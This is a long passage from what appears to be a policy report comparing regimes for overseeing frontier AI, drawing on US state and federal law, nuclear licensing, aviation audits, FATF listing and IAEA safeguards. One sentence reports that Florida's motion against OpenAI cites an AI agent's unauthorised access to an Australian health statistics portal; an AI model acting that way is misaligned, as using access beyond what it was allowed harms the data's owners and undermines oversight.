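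Both state laws mostly require a company to describe its own precautions and then follow them. SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a dangerous model. Only California's attorney general can enforce its safety provisions, so neither the federal government nor the public can sue if the attorney general doesn't. The state also pays for its own investigators, although the models they investigate are used across the country.

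Cities have even less room to make their own rules. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and much of the industry wants Congress to override California's rules in the same way. New York City's experience with a different kind of AI rule suggests that California lost little by excluding its cities. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. The city agency enforcing the rule reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency had relied mainly on complaints, and job applicants seldom know that software has rejected them.

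### Florida's attempt to stop a model

Florida has no law like SB 53, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a stronger remedy than SB 53 offers. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the grounds included the state's law on deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state sought up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI's side moved the case to federal court, but in September a federal judge sent it back, finding that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Under that doctrine, federal law governs a subject so fully that even a state-law claim counts as federal. OpenAI may still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

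On 28 September Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County, a mostly rural part of central Florida, for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The motion cites the Hugging Face breach, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health statistics portal. Uthmeier also uses Altman's own calls for a slowdown to argue that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

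OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The company had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which makes an order seem less urgent but also less burdensome. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

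The request includes an order to keep Florida's children off ChatGPT, which would apply in Florida. It also includes an order against developing models, which would affect every user in the world, though OpenAI develops them mainly in California. For the second order, a judge in one county would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail without a statutory definition. The court would also have to supervise compliance without technical staff. However, an injunction is one of the few tools in American law that can be used before harm occurs, and no federal agency was using one.

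### Washington's efforts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to displace state AI laws, but Congress has so far not passed a statute that does so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws that conflict with them.

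The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has contested each step. It argues that neither a president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This looks right about the president, since an executive order directs federal officials and does not bind state legislatures. The FTC's authority is less clear. Agency rules can override state law when Congress has delegated that power, but a policy statement is not such a rule.

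However, pressure can weaken local rules even without the legal authority to override them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. Colorado had already postponed the original law because its own politicians had doubts, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause.

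Obernolte and Trahan have come closest to a statute with the Great American AI Act, their draft of June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. In exchange, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it offered federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed passing the draft as it stood but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

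The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, went partway in that direction. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days provisionally and then for 90 days at a time. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but would need a written finding of the danger for a final one. The company could ask for a quick hearing and challenge the order before a federal court in Washington. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still use general laws, as Florida is doing. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and seek penalties under the federal law. Up to 51 enforcers could then apply a single standard, so enforcement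 would not stop altogether if the office in Washington were inactive.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would remain in force. The full text was still not public at the end of November. Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after Democrats take control of the House in January.

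### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a single rule point out that developers build a model once for the whole country. Biometric Update reports that the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and wants to bar states from regulating it. Obernolte and Trahan write in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks don't stop at state lines. This argument supports adopting a federal rule better than it supports removing state rules when no federal one exists. The Constitution limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mainly affected farmers in other states.

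The industry also objects to the cost of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. They cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring. Only a few concern frontier safety, and those few are similar, which suggests that complying with all of them would cost a developer much less than the total number of laws implies.

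Expertise is a better argument for federal enforcement. Evaluating a model for its ability to help with biological weapons takes specialists and sometimes classified information, and fifty states can't each hire such a team. But the federal government has not yet funded a large enough team either. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had an appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year.

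The case for state action is mainly that states have acted sooner, as California's disclosure rules took effect while Congress was still discussing drafts, and the federal bills now borrow heavily from them. Having several enforcers also makes it harder for a company to escape enforcement by winning over one government. But this arrangement is less democratic in one respect, because a few large states may set the terms for people elsewhere who cannot vote there.

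A federal floor would keep most of these benefits, but someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective". If federal law required a detailed incident report within 72 hours and a state required a brief one within 24, either could be called stricter. American law on car pollution avoids some of this trouble by limiting the number of rules. California may apply for a federal waiver to set its own standards, and other states can adopt either California's or the national ones, so manufacturers face at most two sets. This arrangement depends on continued federal support, however. In 2025 Congress and the president revoked three of California's waivers, and the state went to court.

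### Authority on loan: the Agreement States

In the United States, the federal government shares the licensing of radioactive materials with the states. Since 1959 the Atomic Energy Act has allowed it to hand over part of its licensing power to a state that asks and can show that it is ready. About 40 "Agreement States" now issue well over four-fifths of the country's licences for radioactive materials, mostly to hospitals, laboratories, and companies that use radiation to inspect welds or measure soil. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, keeps authority over nuclear power plants, imports and exports, and larger quantities of the material that could be used to make a bomb.

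For a state to get an agreement, its governor has to certify that it has an adequate programme, and the NRC has to find the programme adequate to protect health and safety and compatible with the federal one. To be compatible, basic radiation limits and rules that affect work across state borders have to be essentially the same everywhere. In many other areas a state has to meet the purpose of the federal rule but can be stricter, and in some it need not have a rule at all. A firm with a licence from one state can usually work temporarily in another under that licence, which is a form of mutual recognition.

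Every four years or so, a team of NRC staff and officials from other Agreement States examines each programme. They check whether it has enough trained staff, whether inspections are overdue, and how well it handles licences, incidents and allegations. They read case files and accompany state inspectors on visits. A board of senior NRC managers then rates the programme, and the report is public. A state with a weak programme faces closer monitoring, then probation, and finally the suspension or end of its agreement, after notice and the chance of a hearing. In an emergency, the NRC can suspend an agreement without notice or a hearing if the state has failed to act.

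The NRC has never taken authority back against a state's will. Idaho gave up its authority voluntarily in 1991. The NRC put Georgia on probation in 2013 after reviewers found serious weaknesses, and lifted the probation once the state had improved enough. The threat of losing authority probably works, but the NRC is probably also reluctant to carry it out. Taking over a large state's programme would mean finding inspectors for hundreds of licence holders at short notice, so the NRC has good reason to prefer that the state fix the programme itself.

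Undercover tests show the quality of the work more directly. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, invented two companies. The NRC licensed one within 28 days, without a visit. The other applied to Maryland, an Agreement State, and the investigators withdrew the application when officials there said they would inspect the premises. Nine years later the GAO tried three more fake companies, and this time an Agreement State licensed one of them. Neither level of government was reliably better. A dishonest buyer needs only one careless licensing office, because radioactive material is easy to drive across a state line.

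States pay for their own programmes, often through licence fees, and the NRC pays to train their staff. So many states volunteered because they gain control and lower fees for their businesses, while the NRC avoids thousands of inspections. The arrangement depends on having many small, similar users spread across the country.

There are few frontier AI developers, and several of the largest are in California, so delegating their supervision to the states would mostly mean delegating it to one state. A federal review every four years would also be slow compared with how fast models change. These developers are more like nuclear power plants, which the NRC supervises itself. Delegation to the states is a better model for the uses of AI in hospitals, schools, banks and local government, where there are thousands of organisations that state inspectors can visit. A federal agency could supervise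 the models, and states that passed a review could supervise their use.

Grading compatibility by type of rule would also help with the dispute over preemption. Congress could require states to use identical definitions and incident forms, so that their reports can be combined, while letting them set stricter rules on testing or use. Congress would then decide in advance which types of rule states may vary, which would replace a general argument about which law is "more protective."

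The EU already divides banking supervision between central and national authorities. The European Central Bank directly supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the euro area and leaves the smaller ones to national authorities, but it can take over the supervision of any smaller bank when it thinks that necessary. The banks pay for the supervision. Giving the AI Office the same right over high-risk systems would let it step in where a national authority is weak, though with 71 people it could not do so often.

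The main difficulty for the United States is that the states have acted on AI before the federal government. The NRC's predecessor already had rules, inspectors and licence holders when it began handing authority to the states, so it could measure them against a federal programme and fall back on that programme if needed. A federal agency that reviewed California's AI enforcement today would have no binding federal standard to compare it with, and if it took over, it would need to hire many of the same specialists that California is looking for.

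## Auditing governments on how well they regulate

If an American state regulates radioactive materials badly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take back the state's authority to regulate them. An international body can't do that to an independent country, but it can examine the country's regulator, publish the results and let other governments decide whether to keep doing business with the country's companies. Aviation and banking have worked this way since about 2000. National regulators still supervise individual companies, so the international body needs no legal power over an airline or a bank.

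### How ICAO scores a regulator

ICAO began its current series of audits in 1999, after a rise in aircraft accidents. By January 2025 it had audited 187 of its 193 members, and those 187 oversee 99% of international air traffic.

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 entries in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The questions cover eight parts of a safety system: the aviation law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. The country has to produce evidence for each answer, and the auditors mark the answer satisfactory or not. They leave out questions that don't apply, such as those about aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft.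 The country's score is the percentage of the remaining questions with a satisfactory answer.

Every question has the same weight, so a gap in training records can lower a country's score as much as a failure to act against an unsafe airline. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety in the air.

After the audit, the country draws up a plan to correct its failures. ICAO can check the corrections by reviewing documents or sending a team back, and each correction it accepts raises the country's score. Nigeria rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% after a visit in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*. South Africa reached a preliminary 95.12% in the same month, as the lawyers Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher report. The United Arab Emirates has 98.86%, according to Technical Review Middle East's *UAE ranks among world's safest skies with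 top ICAO score*. New Zealand scored 70.05% in its 2025 audit, which is lower than its previous score and about the same as the global average of 70% given by FBC News. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reports that the auditors found no significant safety issue.

The score measures how much of a complete oversight system a government can show it has, which is only loosely related to how often aircraft crash. Few people would conclude from the scores that flying in New Zealand is more dangerous than flying in Nigeria.

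Scores have improved most on the parts of the system that a government can fix with new laws, hiring and manuals. Among the 159 countries with enough data, the average score rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. The first five parts, from the aviation law to technical guidance, gained an average of 9.6 points, while licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems gained an average of 3.7. Resolution remains the weakest part, at 57.14%. ICAO compared a country's latest audit with its previous one in 89 cases, and the score rose in 50 and fell in 39.

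The number of accidents the audits have prevented is difficult to estimate. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number is far lower, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the audits.

### From a bad audit to lost routes

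A low score carries no penalty in itself. ICAO's strongest public warning is a "significant safety concern", which it defines as a country letting the holder of a licence or approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a regulator might certify airlines without checking whether they can maintain their aircraft.

When auditors find such a case, a committee has 15 days to confirm or dismiss it, according to ICAO's *Discussions on SSC and CAP*. ICAO then judges whether the country's response has removed the danger, and keeps reviewing the matter if it hasn't. It marks the country with a red flag on its website and, as ICAO's *USOAP Results* explains, gives the detailed findings to all member states so that they can act on them.

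Auditors visited Thailand in January 2015, for example, and the country reportedly met only 21 of the 100 criteria they inspected, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Thailand didn't correct the problems in time, so ICAO raised the red flag that June. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand in its own rating of foreign regulators.

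The FAA's rating is separate from ICAO's audit, although it uses ICAO's standards and a poor audit result can prompt an FAA visit. FAA staff assess the aviation authority of any country whose airlines fly to the United States or want to, and put it in Category 1 or Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start flying to the United States. Those that already do can usually keep their existing flights under closer inspection but cannot add more, and American airlines must stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

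The penalty therefore falls on every airline in the country, including those with good safety records. This seems unfair, but it gives the airlines a reason to press their government for a better regulator. Thailand set up a new aviation authority, which rechecked the country's airlines, and ICAO lifted the red flag in 2017. The FAA didn't restore Category 1 until 2025.

A national rating can also benefit the country that issues it. The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. During that time, American airlines could keep adding flights to Mexico, while Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States. There is no good evidence that the FAA acted to favor American airlines. ICAO's parallel audits help guard against that suspicion because a downgraded country can point to a second opinion.

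Countries that have already lost most of their routes have less to fear. ICAO also flagged Russia (Aviation Week, *ICAO Places Red Flag On Russia's Ability To Oversee Commercial Fleet*), but by then the United States and the EU had closed their airspace to Russian airlines because of the invasion of Ukraine. An audit can also miss serious problems in a strong system. The Air Current reported that ICAO found no significant safety concern at the FAA while American lawmakers were questioning the agency's oversight of Boeing, the maker of the 737 MAX.

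### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of rich democracies founded in 1989, sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine banks. It and nine regional bodies evaluate more than 200 countries and territories.

The evaluators are mostly officials from other governments, such as bank supervisors, prosecutors and financial investigators. They study the country's laws, spend about two weeks interviewing officials and companies, and draft a report. The FATF's members then argue over the ratings in a plenary meeting, and the FATF publishes the final version.

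Each country gets two sets of ratings. The first covers its laws and institutions, which the evaluators compare with the FATF's 40 recommendations and rate from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The second covers effectiveness, which the evaluators rate from "high" to "low" on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors catch careless banks and whether courts convict money launderers. A country that has an excellent law against money laundering but never uses it can therefore get a low effectiveness rating.

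Countries with bad enough ratings go into a review and usually have a year to improve. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country went into review if, for example, it was rated "low" on six of the 11 outcomes. If a country doesn't improve enough, its government agrees to an action plan with deadlines and the FATF puts the country on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The FATF updates the list three times a year, and removes a country after a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan. In June 2026 the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs.

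The black list is for the most serious cases. The FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to customers and payments from a blacklisted country, and in the worst cases to take countermeasures, such as banning its banks from opening branches. In 2025 the list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

FATF's *grey list* (2026) describes the countries on it as "actively working with the FATF" to correct their weaknesses. Banks and national regulators still react to the listing. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased* (2026) acknowledges that the FATF does not call for extra checks on listed countries, but encourages firms to take those countries' risks into account when assessing customers and transactions. Private companies thus impose much of the penalty without any government ordering it.

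### What does grey-listing cost?

The best-known estimate, from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The paper compared flows of foreign money into 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, so the paper used a machine-learning method to select which differences to control for. In separate estimates, direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%.

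A fall of 7.6% of GDP is very large, since many developing countries receive less than that from abroad in a normal year. The method can control only for differences that appear in the data. If a government's growing corruption was already driving investors away and also led to the listing, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

Other evidence suggests a smaller or less consistent effect. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and found that grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. The United Arab Emirates attracted record direct investment in 2022 and 2023 while on the grey list. A rich financial centre can probably absorb a listing more easily than a poor country that depends on a few foreign banks. The 7.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to what any particular country will lose,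 though governments' efforts to get off the list suggest they expect to lose something.

### Three complaints about the FATF

Critics complain that countries adopt the FATF's recommendations on paper without doing much to stop money laundering. By the FATF's own count, 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but nobody knows whether criminals launder less money. The FATF introduced the effectiveness ratings largely in response to this complaint. The ratings help because countries can't improve them much by passing a law just before the evaluators arrive. But they still measure what officials do, such as prosecutions and confiscations, because the total amount of laundered money is unknown.

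A second complaint is that banks abandon poor countries. A bank in a small country needs a "correspondent" bank abroad to make payments in dollars or euros, and that bank may decide the small profit isn't worth the risk of a fine. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, with larger falls in countries with weak controls. The FATF replies that its standards call for banks to judge customers case by case, not cut off whole countries. In 2024 it also changed its rules to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and gave the least developed countries two years instead of one to improve before a possible listing. These changes should spare some poor countries from listing, but banks still risk the fines that make them cautious.

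The third complaint is political bias. Pakistan stayed on the grey list until 2022, and in 2021 India's foreign minister said India's efforts had kept it there. The United States received the lowest rating in 2016 for its rules on finding out who owns companies, but was never listed. The FATF can answer that listing depends on the whole set of ratings, and that its published criteria and detailed reports let outsiders check whether it treats countries alike. This answer is fairly strong on how countries enter the review, but weaker on how they leave, because leaving requires the other members to agree that the country has done enough.

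### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose combining features of these systems. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had adopted and could enforce them. Each country would license its own developers, large data centres and most capable models. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's present threshold, and expect the number to change as methods improve.

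Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. Trager and colleagues think international trade law would allow such restrictions, because it has exceptions for safety and national security.

An optional rule would make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Governments are usually reluctant to punish a rule-breaker, but under this rule the punishment would happen unless they acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to start and could collapse if one large market left.

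National regulators would still examine developers. The United States or China should find this easier to accept than visits from international inspectors, who might learn how to build a frontier model and pass that knowledge on. Countries with too few specialists could ask the new organisation to monitor their companies. ICAO does something similar. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

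An imaginary country has one frontier developer, which earns €3 billion a year, €2 billion of it from customers in certified countries. Auditors ask 200 applicable questions and find 160 answers satisfactory, so the country scores 80%. But most of the 40 unsatisfactory answers concern supervision. The regulator has licensed the developer's latest model without the safety tests that national law requires, because nobody on its staff could run them.

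The auditors treat this as equivalent to a significant safety concern. A committee confirms it within 15 days and gives the government 90 days to have the model tested. The government does nothing, so the organisation suspends the government's certificate. Other members then block the model and stop selling chips to the country. The developer stands to lose €2 billion a year in sales. A team of 100 specialists at €200,000 each would cost the government €20 million a year, a hundredth of those lost sales. The government would be foolish not to hire them, or at least ask the organisation to do the tests.

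Now suppose one large member, which buys half of the developer's exports, refuses to join the ban. The loss falls to €1 billion, still far more than the cost of the specialists. But companies in the other member countries can't use a model that their competitors can, so they ask their governments for exemptions. If enough of them get exemptions, the developer loses very little and its government can put off hiring the specialists.

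The threat would also be weak against a country that makes its own chips and sells most of its AI at home. This could describe the United States, and perhaps China before long. The plan would work less well on countries that depend less on trade with the members, and the leading developers are in the countries that depend on it least. Both governments would therefore have to want the system, as the United States wanted ICAO and the FATF.

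Blocking an aircraft is also much easier than blocking a product made with AI. Every airliner has a registration number and needs permission to land. A customs officer looking at a car cannot tell whether its designers used an uncertified model, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. Members could more easily enforce a ban on selling access to the model, or on the developer's business with large companies and governments, so a workable version of the plan would probably start with those bans.

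The idea of copying the FATF has since come up again. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body that would work with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the proposal only if they add enforcement, and cites FATF blacklisting as a precedent. However, the FATF issued its first blacklist about a decade after its first recommendations.

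### What an AI auditor would measure

ICAO and the FATF had agreed standards before they began grading governments. AI has no equivalent standards, so an auditor would first have to choose what a good regulator should be able to do. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, made one such choice in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators and puts each in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D. The report gives no overall score or ranking.

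One indicator is about enforcement across borders. It has six tests:

- The national accreditation body has signed an international mutual recognition arrangement.
- The country has a cooperation agreement on regulating AI.
- It has a way to handle cross-border complaints about AI.
- It has carried out a joint investigation, or given or received enforcement help, since 2024.
- A court or regulator has ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024.
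- The country reviews foreign AI services for compliance or controls their access to its market.

A country needs all six for tier S. For tier A, it needs the joint investigation or help, the ruling, and either the complaints process or the control of foreign services. A country that has only signed agreements gets a D, which avoids the worst of the box-ticking problem. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, reached the top two tiers.

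But a single joint investigation counts as much as 50, and the indicator doesn't consider how long cases take or whether anyone pays the fines. Ireland, for example, has imposed large fines for privacy violations but collected little of the money. The researchers also used only public documents, so a "no" means only that they found no evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence for a similar reason, since outsiders can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist. Several large AI companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, contributed to the World Internet Conference's work, which is another reason to want auditors independent of the industry.

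Auditors would learn more if they could visit the regulator. The table shows what earns a country tier A on four of the indicators, the share of countries in tier S or A, and a practical test that visiting auditors could add.

| What the regulator should be able to do | Evidence for tier A | Countries in tier S or A | A test for visiting auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about incidents | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling an incident | About a quarter | Pick incidents from a developer's logs and see whether the regulator knew about them |
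| Stop a dangerous system | A power to suspend or withdraw systems, and a record of using it | About a fifth | Run a drill and time how long the order takes |
| Check a developer's safety work | An official assessment scheme, with continued supervision or published results | More than 40% | Ask staff to repeat one of the developer's tests |
| Enforce across borders | Joint investigations and rulings on foreign providers, with a complaints process or market controls | Fewer than 30% | Send a request for evidence from another country and count the days |

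By contrast, about two-thirds of the countries reached the top two tiers for setting and updating standards. The pattern is much the same in aviation, where governments have improved their laws and staffing faster than their surveillance.

Practical tests need skilled auditors. ICAO has trained more than 110 of its auditors to tell a process that exists on paper from one that people use, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). Even so, it carried out only 20 audits and other checks in 2025, and seven more were postponed. An AI auditor would have fewer countries to visit, at least at first, because so few host frontier developers. But it would have to go back more often, because AI changes quickly. The FATF evaluates a country about every six years, and ChatGPT did not exist six years ago. ICAO is already considering a time limit on old audit results in aviation.

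Publishing the results is harder for AI than for aviation safety, because a report that a regulator had missed weak security at a laboratory would help thieves choose a target. ICAO has the same problem in its separate audits of airport and airline security. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency*, a country has up to 15 days to deal with a serious security concern. If it fails, ICAO uses a secure website to tell other governments that the concern exists, without giving details. An AI auditor could treat its security findings the same way and publish its other findings, though customers and investors could then react only to the published ones.

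## Inspection by an international agency

ICAO's auditors examine a country's aviation regulator and leave that regulator to inspect the airlines. International inspectors of nuclear and chemical plants visit the sites themselves, where they weigh material, read the operator's records and take samples. They still rely on national authorities, which collect the records, escort the inspectors and have the legal power to penalise the operator. The inspectors' main job is to check whether a government's account of what happens on its territory is true.

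### How the IAEA checks a country's nuclear accounts

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at plants they volunteer for inspection.

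Safeguards begin with the country's own accounts. A plant's operator measures and records the material that arrives, leaves and stays. The national authority checks these figures and reports them to the IAEA. It also has to tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build or authorise one, so that inspectors can study the design and later compare it with the finished building. The quality of the national authority can affect how the agency inspects. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists six factors that shape its plans for each country, and one is the technical ability of the country's accounting system, including whether the authority carries out its own inspections.

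Some countries are also inspected by regional agencies. Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, has its own inspectors, who often work alongside the IAEA's. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The IAEA inspects both countries as well.

IAEA inspectors compare the ledger with the country's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. The agency also checks one country's recorded shipments against another's recorded receipts. Between visits it uses cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to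 Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The IAEA plans its inspections around an amount of nuclear material and the time a country would need to turn that material into metal parts for a bomb. The amount, called a "significant quantity", is roughly how much material a country would need before the IAEA could no longer rule out that it could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in manufacturing.

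| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure chemical compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, such as most reactor fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

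Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The times in the third column are for a country that has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made the other parts of the weapon.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The two don't match for metal, because an alarm raised on schedule, a month after a diversion, could come weeks after a well-prepared government had finished the weapon parts. Inspectors also need access to meet the goal. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, but Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has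 not let inspectors into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025.

### A year's accounts at a plutonium plant

An imaginary plant separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, so its ledger shows that 130 kg should remain. The staff measure what is there and find 124 kg. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

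(120 + 800 − 790) − 124 = 6 kg

A gap of 6 kg can arise without anyone taking plutonium, because some of it sticks to pipes and vessels and every measurement has some error. For this kind of plant, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1%, a figure it has used since the 1970s. One per cent of the 800 kg that passed through the plant is 8 kg, so a 6 kg gap is unremarkable.

The same error limits what inspectors can conclude from the accounts. Suppose that they investigate whenever the gap exceeds 13 kg, which measurement error alone would cause in about one year in 20. If 8 kg had gone missing, the measured gap would exceed 13 kg only about a quarter of the time. At a plant that handled 100 kg a year, the standard error would be only 1 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would be hard to miss.

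Large plants therefore need cameras, seals and more frequent measurement as well as annual accounts. Measurement error is hardly a problem at an ordinary power reactor, because the material sits in numbered fuel assemblies that inspectors can count.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found the accounts in order. The accounts left out a secret programme with thousands of staff that was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they found the programme. Part of it was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had already been visiting.

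The IAEA had the right in principle to ask for a special inspection at undeclared sites, but it had little information about where to look and concentrated on declared material. Inspectors could also detect the diversion of declared material too late. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared research-reactor fuel, and allied bombing stopped it.

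Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a country can add to its existing safeguards. It requires the country to report on uranium mines, factories that make specialised nuclear equipment, research that uses no nuclear material and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic traces. Even long after the equipment has gone, these traces may show that somebody enriched uranium in a room. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the largest changes to safeguards came after 1991 and changed the work of both national regulators and inspectors.

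A country with the protocol can receive a stronger finding, called the broader conclusion, that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For a country without the protocol, the IAEA's finding normally covers only the material the country has declared. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of 137 countries with a protocol in 2024, according to its summary for that year. The rest had not necessarily done anything wrong, since the agency can take years to reach that conclusion. By the middle of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 other states with safeguards did not, according to the IAEA.

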